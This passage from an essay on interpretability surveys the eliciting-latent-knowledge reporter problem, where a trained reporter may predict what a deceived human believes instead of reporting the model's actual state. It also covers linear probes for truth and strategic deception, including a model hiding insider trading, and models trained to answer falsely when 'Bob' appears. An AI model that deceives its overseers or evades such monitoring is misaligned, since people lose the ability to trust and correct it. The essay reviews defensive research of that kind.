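| Overcomplete dictionary | One entry to read, if the concept has its own | Good reconstructions, but many entries lack names and may differ between training runs | One vector to add, though this also shifts the readings of overlapping concepts |
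| Subspaces and blocks | A decoder to train on the right block | A description domain by domain | Edits between blocks are safer than edits within one |
| Concept lattice | Thresholds to apply, with entailments as a check | A place among general and specific concepts, without degrees | A guide to which combinations are impossible |
| Many-to-many correspondence | Several units to combine | A record of every match, which loose rules can make uninformative | Several units to change, each of which may serve other concepts |

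*Neurons Speak in Ranges* suggests a more precise way to edit a neuron that responds to several concepts. It reports that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with little overlap. An engineer could then change the activation only when it falls in the range for the concept she wants to edit.

Answering one question is the least demanding use of a partial map, and it is all that Christiano and colleagues need. Their difficulty is finding the right function.

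### Translating the model or predicting the human

Christiano and colleagues use the term "reporter" for a function that answers questions about a model's state. They want a direct translator, which uses the state to determine whether the diamond is in the vault. But training could instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

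Suppose researchers train a reporter on 10,000 videos in which people can tell whether the diamond is there. The translator and the simulator would both answer all 10,000 questions correctly, so the labels give no reason to prefer the translator. They differ only when the video is deceptive. If a thief has left a convincing fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

More labels of the same kind would not help. If the researchers included videos that fooled them, they would label the fakes as diamonds, and training would penalise the translator for answering correctly.

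The simulator may also be easier to learn. If the model represents the world very differently from people, translation could require a long, complicated computation. Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or that give conflicting answers to different questions. For each remedy, they describe a situation in which training could still produce a simulator.

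Even if the diamond has its own latent, that latent could come to mean "looks like a diamond to a person" if it learns from people's labels and those labels always match what people see. Marconato and colleagues' naming game could reveal the error only if someone could remove the diamond while keeping its appearance the same. Cammarata's approach doesn't train on people's answers to the question, so a reporter has no answers to imitate. But the person interpreting the neurons could still mistake one that tracks appearances for one that tracks the diamond.

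### Whether probes follow the truth

Researchers can study a simpler version of this problem by training a probe on data where truth correlates with another feature, then testing it on data where that correlation doesn't hold. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on language models' states for simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. Probes trained only on affirmative statements could fail on negated ones. The probes may have picked up another feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Training on both statements and their opposites improved the results.

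A 2025 study by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, is less encouraging. They trained linear probes to detect whether a model's answers were correct. Probes from different tasks had little in common and transferred poorly, and combining several probes didn't solve the problem. But a model can answer wrongly because it lacks the right information, so whether an answer is correct is not quite the same as whether the model represents it as true.

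Probes have been more successful at detecting deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, a probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too unreliable as a defence against deception.

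The closest test of the reporter problem is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes on prompts where the models answered truthfully. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between prompts that produced truthful answers and prompts that produced untruthful ones. On questions harder than those in the probe's training data, it recovered 75%. So a probe can identify the correct answer even when the model gives a false one. However, the researchers knew the correct answers and had created the errors themselves.

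Results for other concepts are mixed too. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map to one set of human similarity judgements, and the map also improved agreement with two other sets. Schut and colleagues cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent conclusions about a network's concepts.

Probes seem to generalise best when the training examples separate the target from whatever usually accompanies it. Researchers can build such examples for negation because they know about it in advance, but a model that hides tampering might separate truth from appearance in a way nobody has thought of.

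A direct test would use a simulated vault whose designers always know where the diamond is. One team would train reporters only on videos that people judge correctly, and another would invent new kinds of tampering that fool people. Some reporters would receive the model's raw state, while others would receive only the readings of named concepts, from a vocabulary both teams had fixed in advance. If both kinds of reporter stayed accurate under the new tampering, people who consider a detailed concept map essential should become less confident. If only the reporters with named concepts stayed accurate, those who trust a simple probe should accept that the map is worth the effort of building. If both kinds gave the answers a fooled person would give, both camps would face the same problem, and a better map of the same concepts would be unlikely to solve it.
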